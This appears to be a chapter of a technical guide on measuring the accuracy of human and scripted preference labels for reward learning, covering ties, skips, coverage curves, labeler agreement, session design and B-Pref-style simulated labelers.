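Some interfaces offer an "equal" button alongside or instead of a skip button. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) compares three ways of handling ties when people choose between the outputs of two AI models: drop them, count each as half a vote for each side, or count them all against one side. If the 40 unanswered queries in the example are ties, dropping them gives an accuracy of 0.85, half credit gives 0.71, and no credit gives 0.51. Half credit matches the forced-choice figure because a coin flip is right half the time.

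Dropping ties makes the result look better than it is, because ties are not a random sample of the queries. Lee analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. The median tie rate was 11.4% across pairs of models with enough votes, but 21.1% among closely matched pairs. Lee therefore describes dropping ties as a best-case analysis.

None of these options rewards a labeler for recognizing a real tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, faced this problem with software that scores machine translations. They checked its scores against expert ratings, which tied on up to 53% of pairs. Their solution sorts all pairs into five counts and gives credit for correct ties. Applied to the table above, with below-threshold queries as true ties and skips as the labeler's ties, the counts are:

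| Outcome | Queries |
|---|---|
| Right answer, no true tie | 47 |
| Wrong answer, no true tie | 5 |
| Answer given to a true tie | 8 |
| Skip without a true tie | 18 |
| Skip on a true tie | 22 |

Accuracy with credit for ties is (47 + 22)/100, or 0.69. Deutsch and colleagues also compute precision and recall for ties. The labeler skipped 40 queries, 22 of which were true ties (precision 0.55), out of 30 true ties in total (recall 0.73). Both figures are worth reporting because the combined score depends heavily on the mix of queries. A labeler who skipped everything would score well on a set of mostly near-ties.

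Deutsch and colleagues also showed that a measure that ignores ties can be gamed. They rounded one program's scores into coarse buckets, which turned many hard comparisons into ties. Groups containing only ties then dropped out of the calculation, and the program's correlation with the experts rose substantially. A labeler who skips every hard query raises label accuracy in the same way, even without intending to cheat, so reports of label accuracy need to include the clarity ratio.

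Exact ties in the ground truth are common when the standard is final success, and a careless script will mark one of the two possible answers wrong. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, for instance, the error-free label is 1 if the second segment has the higher return and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a win for the first segment. An evaluator who reused that rule as an answer key would mark "second" wrong on every tied query. It is safer to leave ties out of the accuracy calculation and report how many there were.

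### Chance level and results below it

Random answers are right half the time, so accuracy on answered queries has a chance level of 0.5. The share of correct answers among all queries has a chance level of half the clarity ratio, or 0.30 in the example, so a labeler who scores 0.51 on that measure is doing much better than guessing. A labeler who always presses the left key would instead have an accuracy of 0.7 on answered queries if the software put the better segment on the left 70% of the time, so the software should randomize the sides.

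Random mistakes push label accuracy towards 50% but not below it, so accuracy well below 50% on a large set of labels needs another explanation. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked two sets of human preferences for a simulated robot hand that manipulates a pen, and found that 60% of the preferences in one set and 55% in the other contradicted the ground-truth reward. They call this noise, but the cause could instead be labelers who consistently wanted something other than the reward, or a program that stored the two segments in the wrong order.

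The treatment of ties could also explain some of the low accuracy. Yang and colleagues describe a label for equal preference but don't state how they counted it. If a third of the labels in the first set were "equal" and counted as contradictions, 40 of the remaining 67 in every hundred would be right, an accuracy of 60%. Without a separate count of ties, readers can't tell whether those labelers were worse than chance or merely undecided.

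### Comparing accuracy at equal coverage

Suppose a second labeler answers 80 of the same 100 queries and gets 64 right. This labeler has higher clarity than the first (0.80 against 0.60) but lower accuracy (0.80 against 0.85), so it isn't obvious who is better. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes the same conflict in its survey of classifiers that can decline to answer. Such a classifier can raise its accuracy by answering only the cases it is most confident about. Researchers in that field call the share of answered cases "coverage", which here is the clarity ratio.

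To compare the two labelers fairly, the evaluator needs the first labeler's accuracy at a coverage of 0.80. The evaluator can get this by having that labeler answer every query and rate their confidence. The procedure in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) sorts the cases from most to least certain and computes the error rate for the first case, the first two, and so on. Plotting each error rate against the share of cases included gives a risk–coverage curve. With only four possible confidence ratings, the first labeler's curve has four points.

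| Answers included | Coverage | Right | Accuracy | Wrong over all queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0.30 | 28 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Also fairly sure | 0.60 | 51 of 60 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Also unsure | 0.80 | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Also guesses | 1.00 | 71 of 100 | 0.71 | 0.29 |

At a coverage of 0.80, the second labeler is slightly more accurate than the first (80% versus 78%), despite having a lower headline accuracy. This comparison assumes that the first labeler, if allowed to skip queries, would skip those with the lowest confidence ratings.

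Reporting accuracy at one or two fixed levels of coverage is often enough. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which evaluates AI systems on scientific reasoning, uses levels of 0.8 and 0.9. Other studies summarize the whole curve by the area under it, which is the average error rate across all levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues object that this gives too much weight to confident mistakes. With 100 queries, a wrong answer at the top of the confidence ranking adds 0.052 to the area, while one at position 50 adds 0.007. They instead divide the number of wrong answers included by the total number of queries (the last column of the table), so the same two mistakes add 0.010 and 0.005. In their tests on classifiers, this change altered the rankings of methods on five of six datasets.

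### Weighting errors by return difference

Label accuracy counts a wrong answer on a near-tie the same as a wrong answer on a pair where one robot runs and the other lies on its back. A weighted version uses the return difference $d_i$ of each answered query:

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\text{sum of } d_i \text{ over right answers}}{\text{sum of } d_i \text{ over all answers}}$$

Suppose that the 52 answered queries above the threshold have an average return difference of 10 and the 8 below it have an average of 2, for a total of 536. If the five wrong answers above the threshold have differences of 6 each and the four below it have differences of 2 each, the wrong answers account for 38 of that total, and weighted accuracy is 0.93. If the five have differences of 20 each instead, the wrong answers account for 108, and weighted accuracy falls to 0.80. Ordinary accuracy is 0.85 in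 both cases.

Weighted accuracy better reflects how much errors harm training, since the Bradley–Terry loss penalizes a wrong label more heavily when the return difference is large. But it depends on the reward function's scale and shaping, and a few pairs with very large differences can dominate it. It therefore works best as a supplement to ordinary accuracy, for comparing labelers on the same queries under the same reward. Reporting accuracy separately for small, medium and large return differences gives much of the same information and is easier to check. It also shows the mix of queries, which matters because Mu and colleagues found that both clarity and accuracy rise with the return difference.

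### Agreement between labelers

When a task has no known reward, researchers often report how often two labelers agree, and readers may take this for accuracy. The two are different quantities. On a forced choice, two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right with probability $a$ and their errors are independent, the agreement rate is

$$A = a^2 + (1 - a)^2$$

For $a = 0.85$, the agreement rate $a^2 + (1 - a)^2$ is 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. An agreement rate of about 75% can therefore come from labelers who are each 85% accurate or each 15% accurate, since swapping $a$ and $1 - a$ leaves the formula unchanged.

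Labelers' errors are rarely independent, because some queries are harder for everyone. If two labelers are always right on half the queries and independently right 70% of the time on the rest, each is 85% accurate overall, and they agree on 79% of queries. Applying the formula to that agreement rate would give an accuracy of 88%, which is too high.

Labelers who share a bias can agree completely on labels that are all wrong. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a study with five volunteers in which most preferred the lower-return segment in some comparisons, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect. They did so even though the interface displayed each segment's return above the clips as a tiebreaker, which should have pushed the labels towards the ground truth. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists similar biases among people who rate chatbot answers, such as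 preferring longer answers or fluent but wrong ones. Adding more labelers with the same bias makes the agreement look stronger but does not improve accuracy.

Cohen's kappa is a common correction for the agreement that two labelers would reach by chance. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{A - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_e$ is the agreement expected if each labeler kept the same overall share of each answer but gave the answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. If both labelers choose "first" and "second" equally often, $A_e$ is 0.5, and an agreement of 0.745 gives a kappa of 0.49. If skips count as a third answer, and both labelers choose "first" on 30% of queries, "second" on 30% and skip 40%, then $A_e$ is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.34. A kappa that includes skips and one that leaves them out are therefore different measures.

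Kappa also depends on how the software orders the clips. Suppose the better segment comes first in 90% of queries. Two independent labelers, each 85% accurate, will each answer "first" 78% of the time, which raises $A_e$ to 0.66. Their agreement is still 0.745, but kappa drops to 0.26. Randomizing the order avoids this. Kappa can't detect a shared bias, though, because its formula doesn't use the ground truth.

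### Repeated queries

Queries shown twice to the same labeler can put a number on how much of the error comes from slips and how much from a different standard. Suppose the labeler has a stable opinion on every query, which contradicts the ground truth on a share $q$ of them, and each answer misreports that opinion with probability $s$. Then

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - 2s(1 - s) \qquad\qquad \text{accuracy} = (1 - q)(1 - s) + q\,s$$

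If the labeler gives the same answer both times on 90.5% of the repeated queries, $s$ is 0.05. With an accuracy of 0.85, the second equation gives $q$ as about 0.11. So this labeler slips on one answer in twenty and consistently disagrees with the ground truth on about one query in nine. More careful labeling would fix only the slips. Slips are more common on close pairs, so the estimate is rough, and the repeated queries should have the same mix of return differences as the rest.

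The second showing should swap the two sides, so that a labeler who presses the left key whenever unsure will contradict the earlier answer. Without the swap, this habit would look like a consistent opinion. If the repeat comes within a minute or so, labelers may remember the clip, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Over a longer period their standards can drift, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to address this. Repeating some queries within a session and others days later helps to separate drift from ordinary mistakes.

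## Running the labelling session with people

The same person can produce very different clarity and accuracy figures depending on which clips they see, what the researchers tell them and which answers they are allowed to give. Two small experiments show how strongly the choice of queries alone affects the result. Both grouped queries by return difference and checked people's answers against the ground truth.

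| | *S-EPOA* | *CLARIFY* |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers | The authors | The authors |
| Clips | 50 steps, 1.5 seconds | 50 steps, 1.5 seconds |
| Queries per return difference | 60 | 20, over 3 random seeds |
| Return differences | Several levels | 300, 100 and 10 (dial-turn, hammer); 30, 10 and 1 (walker-walk) |
| Skips | None described | Allowed |
| As the difference shrinks | Agreement with ground truth falls | Clarity and accuracy both fall |

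The three levels in *CLARIFY* are probably the same share of the maximum segment reward in every task, although their absolute values differ widely. The maximum reward in Walker-walk is 1 per step, or 50 per segment. With Meta-World's newer reward functions, it is 10 per step, or 500 per segment. If the experiment used those functions, the levels are 60%, 20% and 2% of the maximum in every task. It is unclear from the description whether 20 queries is the total for each level or the number for each seed. If it is the total, one answer changes the clarity ratio by 5 percentage points.

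The fall in accuracy is more informative when labelers can skip queries, because with a forced choice, guessing alone could cause it. Labelers who always knew when they couldn't tell which option was better would skip those queries and stay equally accurate on the rest. In *CLARIFY*, labelers' accuracy fell along with query clarity, so a skip button removes only some of the unreliable labels.

The direction of these results is almost certainly right, but the exact percentages are much less likely to generalize because they come from researchers who labeled their own clips under detailed instructions.

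### Who labels

Authors are convenient labelers because they know the tasks, care about the result and cost nothing extra, but they also know what the experiment is expected to show. An author who expects close pairs to be hard may give up on them sooner, which lowers clarity where the hypothesis predicts it will be low. This can happen without dishonesty, because deciding when a pair is "too similar" is a matter of judgment. Authors may also know how the benchmark's reward works, which an ordinary user of the method would not.

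Outside labelers avoid these problems, but they have to be paid and may not understand the task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited people for their later experiments through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid them about $15 an hour. A session with 50 queries paid $3.75, or $7.50 if it included training in how to judge the clips. Many of the recruits did not understand the task well enough. In the experiment on the wording of the question, the researchers removed 33 of 60 people, so an evaluator who wants ten usable labelers may have to recruit more than twenty.

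The rule for removing people can raise the measured accuracy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed anyone who scored below 3.5 out of 6 on a comprehension survey, and anyone who ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. The last query of each session offered that choice. This attention check was sensible for comparing ways of judging, which was their purpose, but in a measurement of label accuracy it removes people for giving wrong answers. Suppose the 27 people who remained were 85% accurate and the 33 others were 60% accurate. Accuracy would be 85% after the exclusions and 71% before them.

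An evaluator can limit this effect by using separate check queries, leaving them out of the score, and reporting accuracy both with and without the excluded people. The evaluator should also report exclusions by group. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by regret, only 1 of 11 failed the checks, compared with 9 of 19 in each of the other two groups, one untrained and one trained to judge by summed reward. The numbers are small, but the people who remained in the regret group had been selected much less heavily than those who remained in the other two.

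### What labelers see

Most studies show two short videos, but the playback speed varies. A 50-step clip that lasts 1.5 seconds plays at about 33 steps per second. *STAIR* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) showed 50 steps in about 2 seconds in one labeling task (25 steps per second) and 20 steps in about 1 second in another (20 steps per second). Slower playback makes a stumble easier to see and a fast robot look slower. Every clip in a comparison should therefore play at the same speed, and the evaluator should report that speed and the clip's length.

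Some interfaces show labellers information that isn't in the video. In *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers compared animations of a robot arm opening a window, and the screen also showed each segment's return. The volunteers read a task description, did a short practice round and then chose a segment with the left or right arrow key. Each training run used 400 answers, in batches of 20.

In some cases, most labellers chose the segment with the lower return, which shows that people don't always pick the higher score even when it is displayed. The paper gives no overall rate of agreement with the returns, so these cases could be common or rare.

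Showing labellers a score can influence their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this on the delivery task with 39 people who saw each path's summed reward, 43 who saw its regret and 42 who saw neither. The researchers asked "Which shows better behavior?" and did not tell anyone to use the numbers. In both groups that saw a score, the answers fitted that score significantly better than the third group's answers did (p < 0.01).

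However, the groups did not label the same pairs. One path ended early in 46% of the pairs collected from the summed-reward group, 41% from the regret group and 21% from the group with no numbers. Some of the gap may therefore come from this difference in pairs. The same researchers fixed this in later experiments by giving every group the same 500 pairs.

The volunteers and the van drivers probably differed because the drivers had learned the reward function and their whole task was to maximize the score, whereas the volunteers' task was to open a window and the number was only extra information. With either group, if an evaluator displays the return, label accuracy no longer measures what people can judge from the clips, because some of the correct answers come from reading the number.

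### What labelers are told

Labelers need some description of the goal because they can't see the benchmark's reward. Both return-difference experiments gave them much more guidance, in the form of ranked criteria. The labeler moves to the next criterion only if the two segments are equal on the previous one.

| Task | First criterion | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dial-turn | The arm reaches the dial more accurately | The gripper is closed more appropriately | The arm is closer to the target position |
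| Hammer | The hammerhead is better placed and hits the nail | The robot has a better hold | The hammer has a better orientation |
| Walker-walk | The robot stands more stably | It moves faster or more smoothly | It is more upright |
| Quadruped-walk | The robot stands upright | It moves faster | Its centre is higher off the ground |

The first three rows come from *CLARIFY*, whose instructions also name the part of the reward behind each criterion, such as "the reach component". The last row comes from *S-EPOA*.

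Instructions like these raise measured accuracy by directing attention to the details that affect the reward, some of which a newcomer would overlook, and by replacing the labeler's own idea of the task. Someone who had only heard "turn the dial" would probably watch the dial, and might prefer a clumsy arm that turns it over a neat one that only touches it. The ranked criteria put how well the arm reaches the dial first.

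For the cheetah, *S-EPOA* instructs labelers to choose the faster segment or, if the speeds are similar, the one in which the cheetah travels further. As long as the cheetah runs forwards below the speed at which its reward is capped, the segment return is proportional to the distance covered. Labelers who compare distances are therefore comparing returns by eye, so the instructions nearly give them the correct answer.

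This design is reasonable for testing whether people can see small differences, because it removes most disagreement about what counts as good. It doesn't test whether people's own preferences match the reward.

### When a ranked rule contradicts the reward

Ranked criteria can also lower accuracy, because a ranking ignores how much one segment wins by. Suppose a reward adds three components, and two segments have these scores:

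| | First component | Second | Third | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Segment B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

The ranked rule favors A on the first component alone, but the sum of all three components is higher for B, so a labeler who follows the instructions perfectly gets this query wrong.

The same thing can happen with the actual walker-walk reward. As *Residual Reward Models* sets out, the reward at each step is

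$$r = r_{\text{stand}} \times \frac{5\,r_{\text{move}} + 1}{6}$$

where $r_{\text{stand}}$ combines the height of the torso with how upright it is, and $r_{\text{move}}$ rises with forward speed until the robot reaches 1 metre per second. Suppose one walker stands perfectly still, with $r_{\text{stand}} = 1$ and $r_{\text{move}} = 0$. It earns 0.167 per step, or 8.3 over 50 steps. Another walks at 0.8 metres per second with a slight crouch, so that $r_{\text{stand}} = 0.9$ and $r_{\text{move}} = 0.8$. It earns 0.75 per step, or 37.5 in total.

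The motionless walker stands more stably, so it wins under a strict reading of the ranked rule, but the reward favors the other walker by 29, almost the largest difference in the experiment. Most people would probably decide that both robots are standing well enough and then compare their speed. Accuracy on such pairs therefore depends on how large a difference each labeler treats as a tie, which the instructions don't specify.

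Quadruped-walk has a different problem, because its reward multiplies an uprightness score by a speed score that stops rising at 0.5 metres per second. Suppose one robot walks at 0.6 metres per second with an uprightness score of 0.99, and another walks at 0.9 with a score of 0.95. Both are plainly standing, so a labeler following the instructions would choose the faster one. But both have the maximum speed score, so the more upright robot gets the higher reward, 49.5 to 47.5. The labeler would be counted wrong for preferring extra speed that doesn't raise the reward.

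Neither paper compares ranked criteria with a plain statement of the goal, so the net effect of ranked criteria on accuracy is unknown. An evaluator can check part of this effect without labelers by running a script that applies the ranked rule to the logged reward components, treats small gaps as ties, and counts how often the result contradicts the segment return. If a labeler who followed the rule perfectly would score only 88%, the missing 12 points come from the rule rather than from carelessness.

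Luan and colleagues wrote instructions that describe the desired behaviour without listing parts of the reward. For the window task, they told labelers that the window should slide to a clearly open position with coordinated guidance from the gripper, and that they should give lower priority to a segment in which the arm moves abnormally. Such instructions are closer to what a user could write for a task that has no reward function. The researchers didn't score the answers against the ground truth, so their study doesn't measure how much such instructions reduce accuracy.

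### Training people to use a standard

Another approach is to teach labellers the rule the evaluator will use to mark their labels. In the training experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people learned to calculate either summed reward or regret while driving the delivery van. They then studied a worked example, practised with feedback and labelled 50 pairs each. In a second experiment, people trained on the delivery task but labelled pairs from a different one, in which a spaceship travels to Earth under another reward function. The other two experiments changed only the question labellers were asked.

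The table compares each group with a control group of the same size. "Better" in the last column means that rewards learned from the group's answers led to near-optimal behaviour more often.

| Intervention | People per group | Standard promoted | Shift towards it | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the same task | 10 | Summed reward | Yes (p < 0.01) | Worse |
| | 10 | Regret | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
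| Training on a different task | 10 | Summed reward | Yes (p < 0.01) | Better |
| | 10 | Regret | None | Better |
| New question | 9 | Summed reward | Small (p < 0.05) | Better |
| | 9 | Regret | Not significant | Better |
| New question, task with chance | 10 | Change in expected return | Not significant | Better |
| | 10 | Regret | Not significant | Mixed |

The researchers suspect that training wore out the people who learned to calculate regret and then had to learn a second task. Those people reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule than the summed-reward group did. There was also less room for improvement, as with the reworded question.

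Rewording a question can have an unintended effect. In the task with chance, where the van could enter a tunnel and come out at a random place, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to move people towards change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards regret. An evaluator should therefore test a new wording on a few people before relying on it.

The first row of the table shows that more accurate labels can lead to worse behaviour. People who had learned to add up rewards matched the summed-reward standard much more closely than the control group did, but their labels led to good behaviour less often. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the learning method's summed-reward formula, which can fail to identify the reward in tasks that end at different times.

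### Better labelers or a taught answer key

Everyone in these experiments, including the control groups, learned the reward function before labeling. The training therefore changed how people combined rewards they already knew. The spaceship task supports this reading, at least for summed reward, because people could not have memorized its answers from the delivery task. They applied the same way of judging to new values. The change is an improvement if the software assumes that people judge by summed reward.

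Labelers' accuracy will almost certainly rise if researchers teach them the reward formula and then score their labels with it. Researchers can't teach labelers the values that go into such a formula when the task has no written reward.

A useful test for any help given to labelers is whether they could get it on a task with no reward function. A one-sentence goal passes, as does an instruction to judge only what happens in the clip. Training labelers to add up what happens in a clip also passes if they supply their own values for the events. Showing them the return fails. Ranked criteria fall in between, because a user could easily ask for a robot that puts staying upright ahead of moving fast, but would be unlikely to know that a programmer had included a reward term for closing the gripper.

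Too little instruction also spoils the measurement. If nobody tells labelers whether the robot should walk or run, their accuracy mostly reflects how well they guess the researchers' intentions. The best solution is to assign labelers at random to two groups, give one group only the goal and the other the detailed criteria, and have both label the same queries. If the first group is 78% accurate and the second 90%, the detailed criteria account for about 12 points. The first group's accuracy is the better estimate of how accurate labelers would be on a task without a written reward.

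### Which answers to allow

The studies also handled ties differently. In their preference task, Luan and colleagues let people answer that the first segment was better, the second was better, or the two were indistinguishable. The volunteers in *Residual Reward Models* could press the space bar for a tie, but the researchers asked them to avoid it. A clarity ratio from that session would mostly measure how well the volunteers followed this request.

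An "indistinguishable" button doesn't fit a pair in which each clip is better in a different way. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't judge" let people distinguish a tie from a pair they can't compare.

People also differ in how readily they skip, so the instructions should say when to skip. One workable rule is to skip if a second look at the clips could easily change the answer. Every group in a comparison needs the same rule, since skipping more tends to raise accuracy.

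### Choosing and shuffling the queries

Accuracy depends on the return difference, so the mix of queries largely determines a labeler's overall accuracy. For example, a labeler might be right on 95% of answered queries with large differences, 80% with medium ones and 60% with small ones.

| Share of large, medium and small differences | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 87% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 70% |

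The labeler's ability is the same in both rows. A session may resemble the first row if its clips come from agents of very different quality, or the second if they all come from a single well-trained agent. The evaluator should fix the mix in advance, or at least report accuracy for each level.

The stage of the task a clip shows can also affect the labels. Luan and colleagues themselves answered 20 preference questions per task about one-second clips from well-trained robot arms. They tended to prefer the clip that started later, when the arm was closer to finishing. Many Meta-World rewards also rise as the arm nears its goal, so a person who always picked the later clip could score well on a random set of pairs without noticing how skilfully the arm moved. Recording when each clip started lets the evaluator check accuracy separately on pairs from the same stage.

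When a session compares two query-selection methods, labelers shouldn't know which method chose a query. In a second task, Luan and colleagues did the labelling themselves, giving 50 answers per task on whether two clips showed the same stage. To hide the source of each query, they shuffled queries from their own method, which looks for pairs from the same stage, with queries from an older method. They judged that more of the new method's pairs matched.

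Shuffling only partly hid which method had produced each pair. The labelers had designed one of the methods to find matching pairs, so a matching pair was a clue that it came from that method. That clue could influence their answer on a borderline pair. Outside labelers who don't know what either method does would solve this.

Shuffling is harder when people answer queries while an agent trains, because each batch depends on the answers to the previous one. If a labeler finishes one method's run before starting the other's, the evaluator can't separate the effects of practice and fatigue from the difference between methods. The evaluator can instead train both agents at the same time and send their queries to a single queue in random order. If the methods choose from a fixed dataset and don't need new answers between batches, the evaluator can collect all the queries first and shuffle them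 together.

### A protocol for the session

1. Recruit labelers from outside the research team, and don't tell them what the experiment should show. Write the rules for excluding people before the session starts.
2. Give everyone the goal in one or two sentences. If detailed criteria seem necessary, give them to a randomly chosen half of the labelers.
3. Start with about ten practice queries whose answers are obvious under every standard in the plan. Use them to explain the buttons and the rule for skipping, and don't give feedback on any later answers.
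4. Give each group the same queries with the same mix of return differences. Shuffle the methods and difficulty levels together, randomize which segment appears on the left, and keep returns and method names off the screen.
5. Repeat about one query in ten with the sides swapped, some in the same session and some on another day. Leave the repeats out of the main accuracy figure.
6. Ask for a reason after every skip: the clips look the same, the labeler couldn't see what happened, each clip is better in a different way, or the labeler didn't understand the task.
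7. For every query, save the answer, the response time, the number of replays, the position in the session and the side on which each segment appeared. Store these with the labeler's code number, the selection method and the logged rewards, so that someone else can recompute both measures.

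## Replacing people with programmed or AI labelers

A full session with people is too slow for most benchmark experiments. In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested a method for learning from unreliable answers. Their hardest setting, a robot arm hammering a nail while 30% of the answers were wrong, used 80,000 answers per training run. They compared five preference-learning methods and ran each ten times. At about 900 answers an hour, the pace of the 2017 backflip experiment, one run would take a person 89 hours and all fifty about 4,400, more than two years of full-time work. A script does the same labeling almost instantly and gives every method the same labeler. It also lets researchers change one kind of error at a time, although it makes only the kinds of error they program into it.

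### B-Pref's labeler, line by line

Lee and colleagues' B-Pref script is the usual starting point. It takes segments A and B and their ground-truth rewards, then runs four steps in order.

1. **Skip.** If both segment returns are below a threshold $\delta_{\text{skip}}$, the script discards the query, on the grounds that neither clip shows the desired behaviour.
2. **Tie.** If the return difference is below $\delta_{\text{equal}}$, it records half a vote for each segment.
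3. **Choice.** Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using a modified Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}} \qquad\qquad G = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t$$

4. **Mistake.** With probability $\epsilon$, it flips the chosen preference.

The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the script picks the better segment. When $\beta$ is 0, the script chooses at random, and as $\beta$ approaches infinity, its probability of choosing the segment with the higher $G$ approaches 1. The discount $\gamma$ imitates a short memory by giving later steps more weight, whereas an agent's discount factor gives them less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry 65% of the weight.

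A skip threshold of 0 turns off the first step only if segment returns can't be negative. If rewards can be negative, the pseudocode would still discard a query in which both returns are negative.

B-Pref tests learning methods with six versions of this script, each changing at most one setting:

| Version | Setting | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $\beta \to \infty$, everything else off | No errors |
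| Stoc | $\beta = 1$ | Errors, mostly on close pairs |
| Mistake | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 10% errors at every return difference |
| Skip | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | Fewer answers, no errors |
| Equal | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | Some ties, no errors |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | Errors when the end of a clip is misleading |

The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the current agent's average total reward over a segment. If a walker averages 800 over a 1,000-step episode, the threshold for a 50-step segment is 4. Earlier in training, when it averaged 100, the threshold was 0.5. The same two clips can therefore get a clear preference early in training and be labeled a tie later.

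Stoc has no such adjustment, so its error rate depends on the reward's scale. On a 50-step Control Suite segment, a return difference equal to 2% of the maximum is 1, and the script mislabels 27% of such pairs. On a 25-step Meta-World segment with rewards of up to 10 per step, 2% of the maximum is 5, and the script mislabels 0.7% of such pairs. A method described as "robust to Stoc" can therefore have faced very different error rates on two tasks.

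### Wrong labels hurt more than skips or ties

The two learning methods that Lee and colleagues tested did fairly well with Oracle, Skip and Equal, but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc. They published these results as plots. Cheng and colleagues give numbers for PEBBLE, the stronger of the two methods:

| Labeler | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button Press (success) | Hammer (success) |
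|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Equal | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skip | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
| Myopic | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistake, 10% | 749 | not given | 93% | not given |
| Mistake, 30% | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

The runs with 30% errors did worst even though they had two to four times as many answers as the setup for 10% errors. Skips and ties seem to help on some tasks, but results vary too much between runs to be sure. In Hammer, the standard deviation for Oracle was 45 percentage points.

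The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain the pattern. For a reward model that has recovered the true reward, flipping a label raises the loss by exactly the difference in return between the two segments. Suppose 80 queries have a return difference of 10 and 20 have a difference of 1. A Mistake labeler with a 10% error rate flips about 8 of the pairs with a difference of 10 and 2 of the close pairs, which adds about 82 to the loss. A labeler with the same 90% accuracy who makes all ten errors on close pairs adds only 10. B-Pref's skips and ties introduce no wrong answers, and they affect only pairs with poor segments or small differences.

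Scripted ties and skips are harmless only while their thresholds stay small. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) presents LiRE, which sorts segments into a ranked list by comparing each new one with those already there. The paper's script calls two segments a tie if their returns differ by less than 12.5. Larger thresholds made LiRE perform worse, and at 25 it lost its advantage over ordinary pairwise learning on a button-pressing task. In the *CLARIFY* experiments, Mu and colleagues tested LiRE with a script that skips close pairs. Raising the skip setting from 0.5 to 0.7 cut LiRE's success rate at opening a drawer from 63% to 39%.

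### Four rules for an unclear query

Researchers have used different rules to program unclear queries, and these rules can disagree about the same pair of segments. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward of up to 10 per step and averages 4. Segments last 25 steps and episodes last 500, so the average return is 100 per segment and 2,000 per episode. In a close query, segment A returns 58 and segment B returns 50. In an easy query, A returns 200 and B returns 20. In both queries, A comes from an episode that returned 2,100 and B from one that returned 1,900.

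| Rule | Threshold here | Close query | Easy query |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-Pref: skip if both segments score low | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | A | A |
| *CLARIFY*: skip if the return difference is below $\epsilon H r_{\text{avg}}$ | 0.5 × 25 × 4 = 50 | Skip | A |
| *S-EPOA*: random label if the whole episodes' returns are close | 0.2 × 2,000 = 400 | Coin flip | Coin flip |
| LiRE: tie if the return difference is small | 12.5 | Tie | A |

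The four labelers treat close queries differently. B-Pref's rule adds a correct label to the training set, *CLARIFY*'s adds nothing, *S-EPOA*'s adds a label that is wrong half the time, and LiRE's moves the two predicted returns closer together. A method tuned to one of these labelers may not do well with another.

B-Pref's rule skips a query when both robots are lying on the floor but not when both are walking equally well, so it doesn't test for similarity. Yet when discussing their results, Lee and colleagues describe Skip as dropping queries with similar behaviours, which fits *CLARIFY*'s rule better than their own algorithm.

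*S-EPOA* justifies comparing whole episodes by arguing that people judge a policy by its overall effectiveness. But a person who sees a 1.5-second clip doesn't know how the rest of the episode went. In the easy query, for example, one arm is plainly doing better, but the script still chooses at random.

None of the four rules reproduces what people did in *CLARIFY*'s return-difference experiment, where they both skipped more queries and made more mistakes as the difference shrank.

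### Why a "skip rate" is not the share skipped

*CLARIFY* calls $\epsilon$ the skip rate, but $\epsilon$ only sets the threshold. The share of queries the script skips also depends on how far apart the segments' returns are. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, Mu and colleagues' figures imply that the script skipped 24% to 87% of queries, depending on the task and the query-selection method.

A simple calculation shows why the range is so wide. Suppose return differences follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, so small differences are the most common. The share below a threshold $\delta$ is then $1 - e^{-\delta/m}$. With a threshold of 50, the script skips 39% of queries if the average difference is 100, and 92% if it is 20.

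*S-EPOA* calls its $\epsilon$ an error rate, although it too is a threshold. If 30% of queries fall below it, the script labels those at random and gets about half right, so about 15% of all labels are wrong. In *RIME*, by contrast, an error rate of 0.3 means that the script flips 30% of labels. Any paper that uses a programmed labeler should therefore report the shares of skips, ties and wrong answers that the script actually produced.

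### Calibrating a script to human answers

An evaluator can set these numbers from data by having people label a few hundred queries that cover a range of return differences. For each level of difference, the evaluator then works out how often people answered and how often those answers were right. Suppose people label 100 queries at each of three levels:

| Return difference | People: answered / right | Threshold and 17% flips | Fitted curve |
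|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% / 60% | 0% / none | 40% / 57% |
| 10 | 75% / 80% | 100% / 83% | 75% / 80% |
| 50 | 95% / 95% | 100% / 83% | 95% / 95% |
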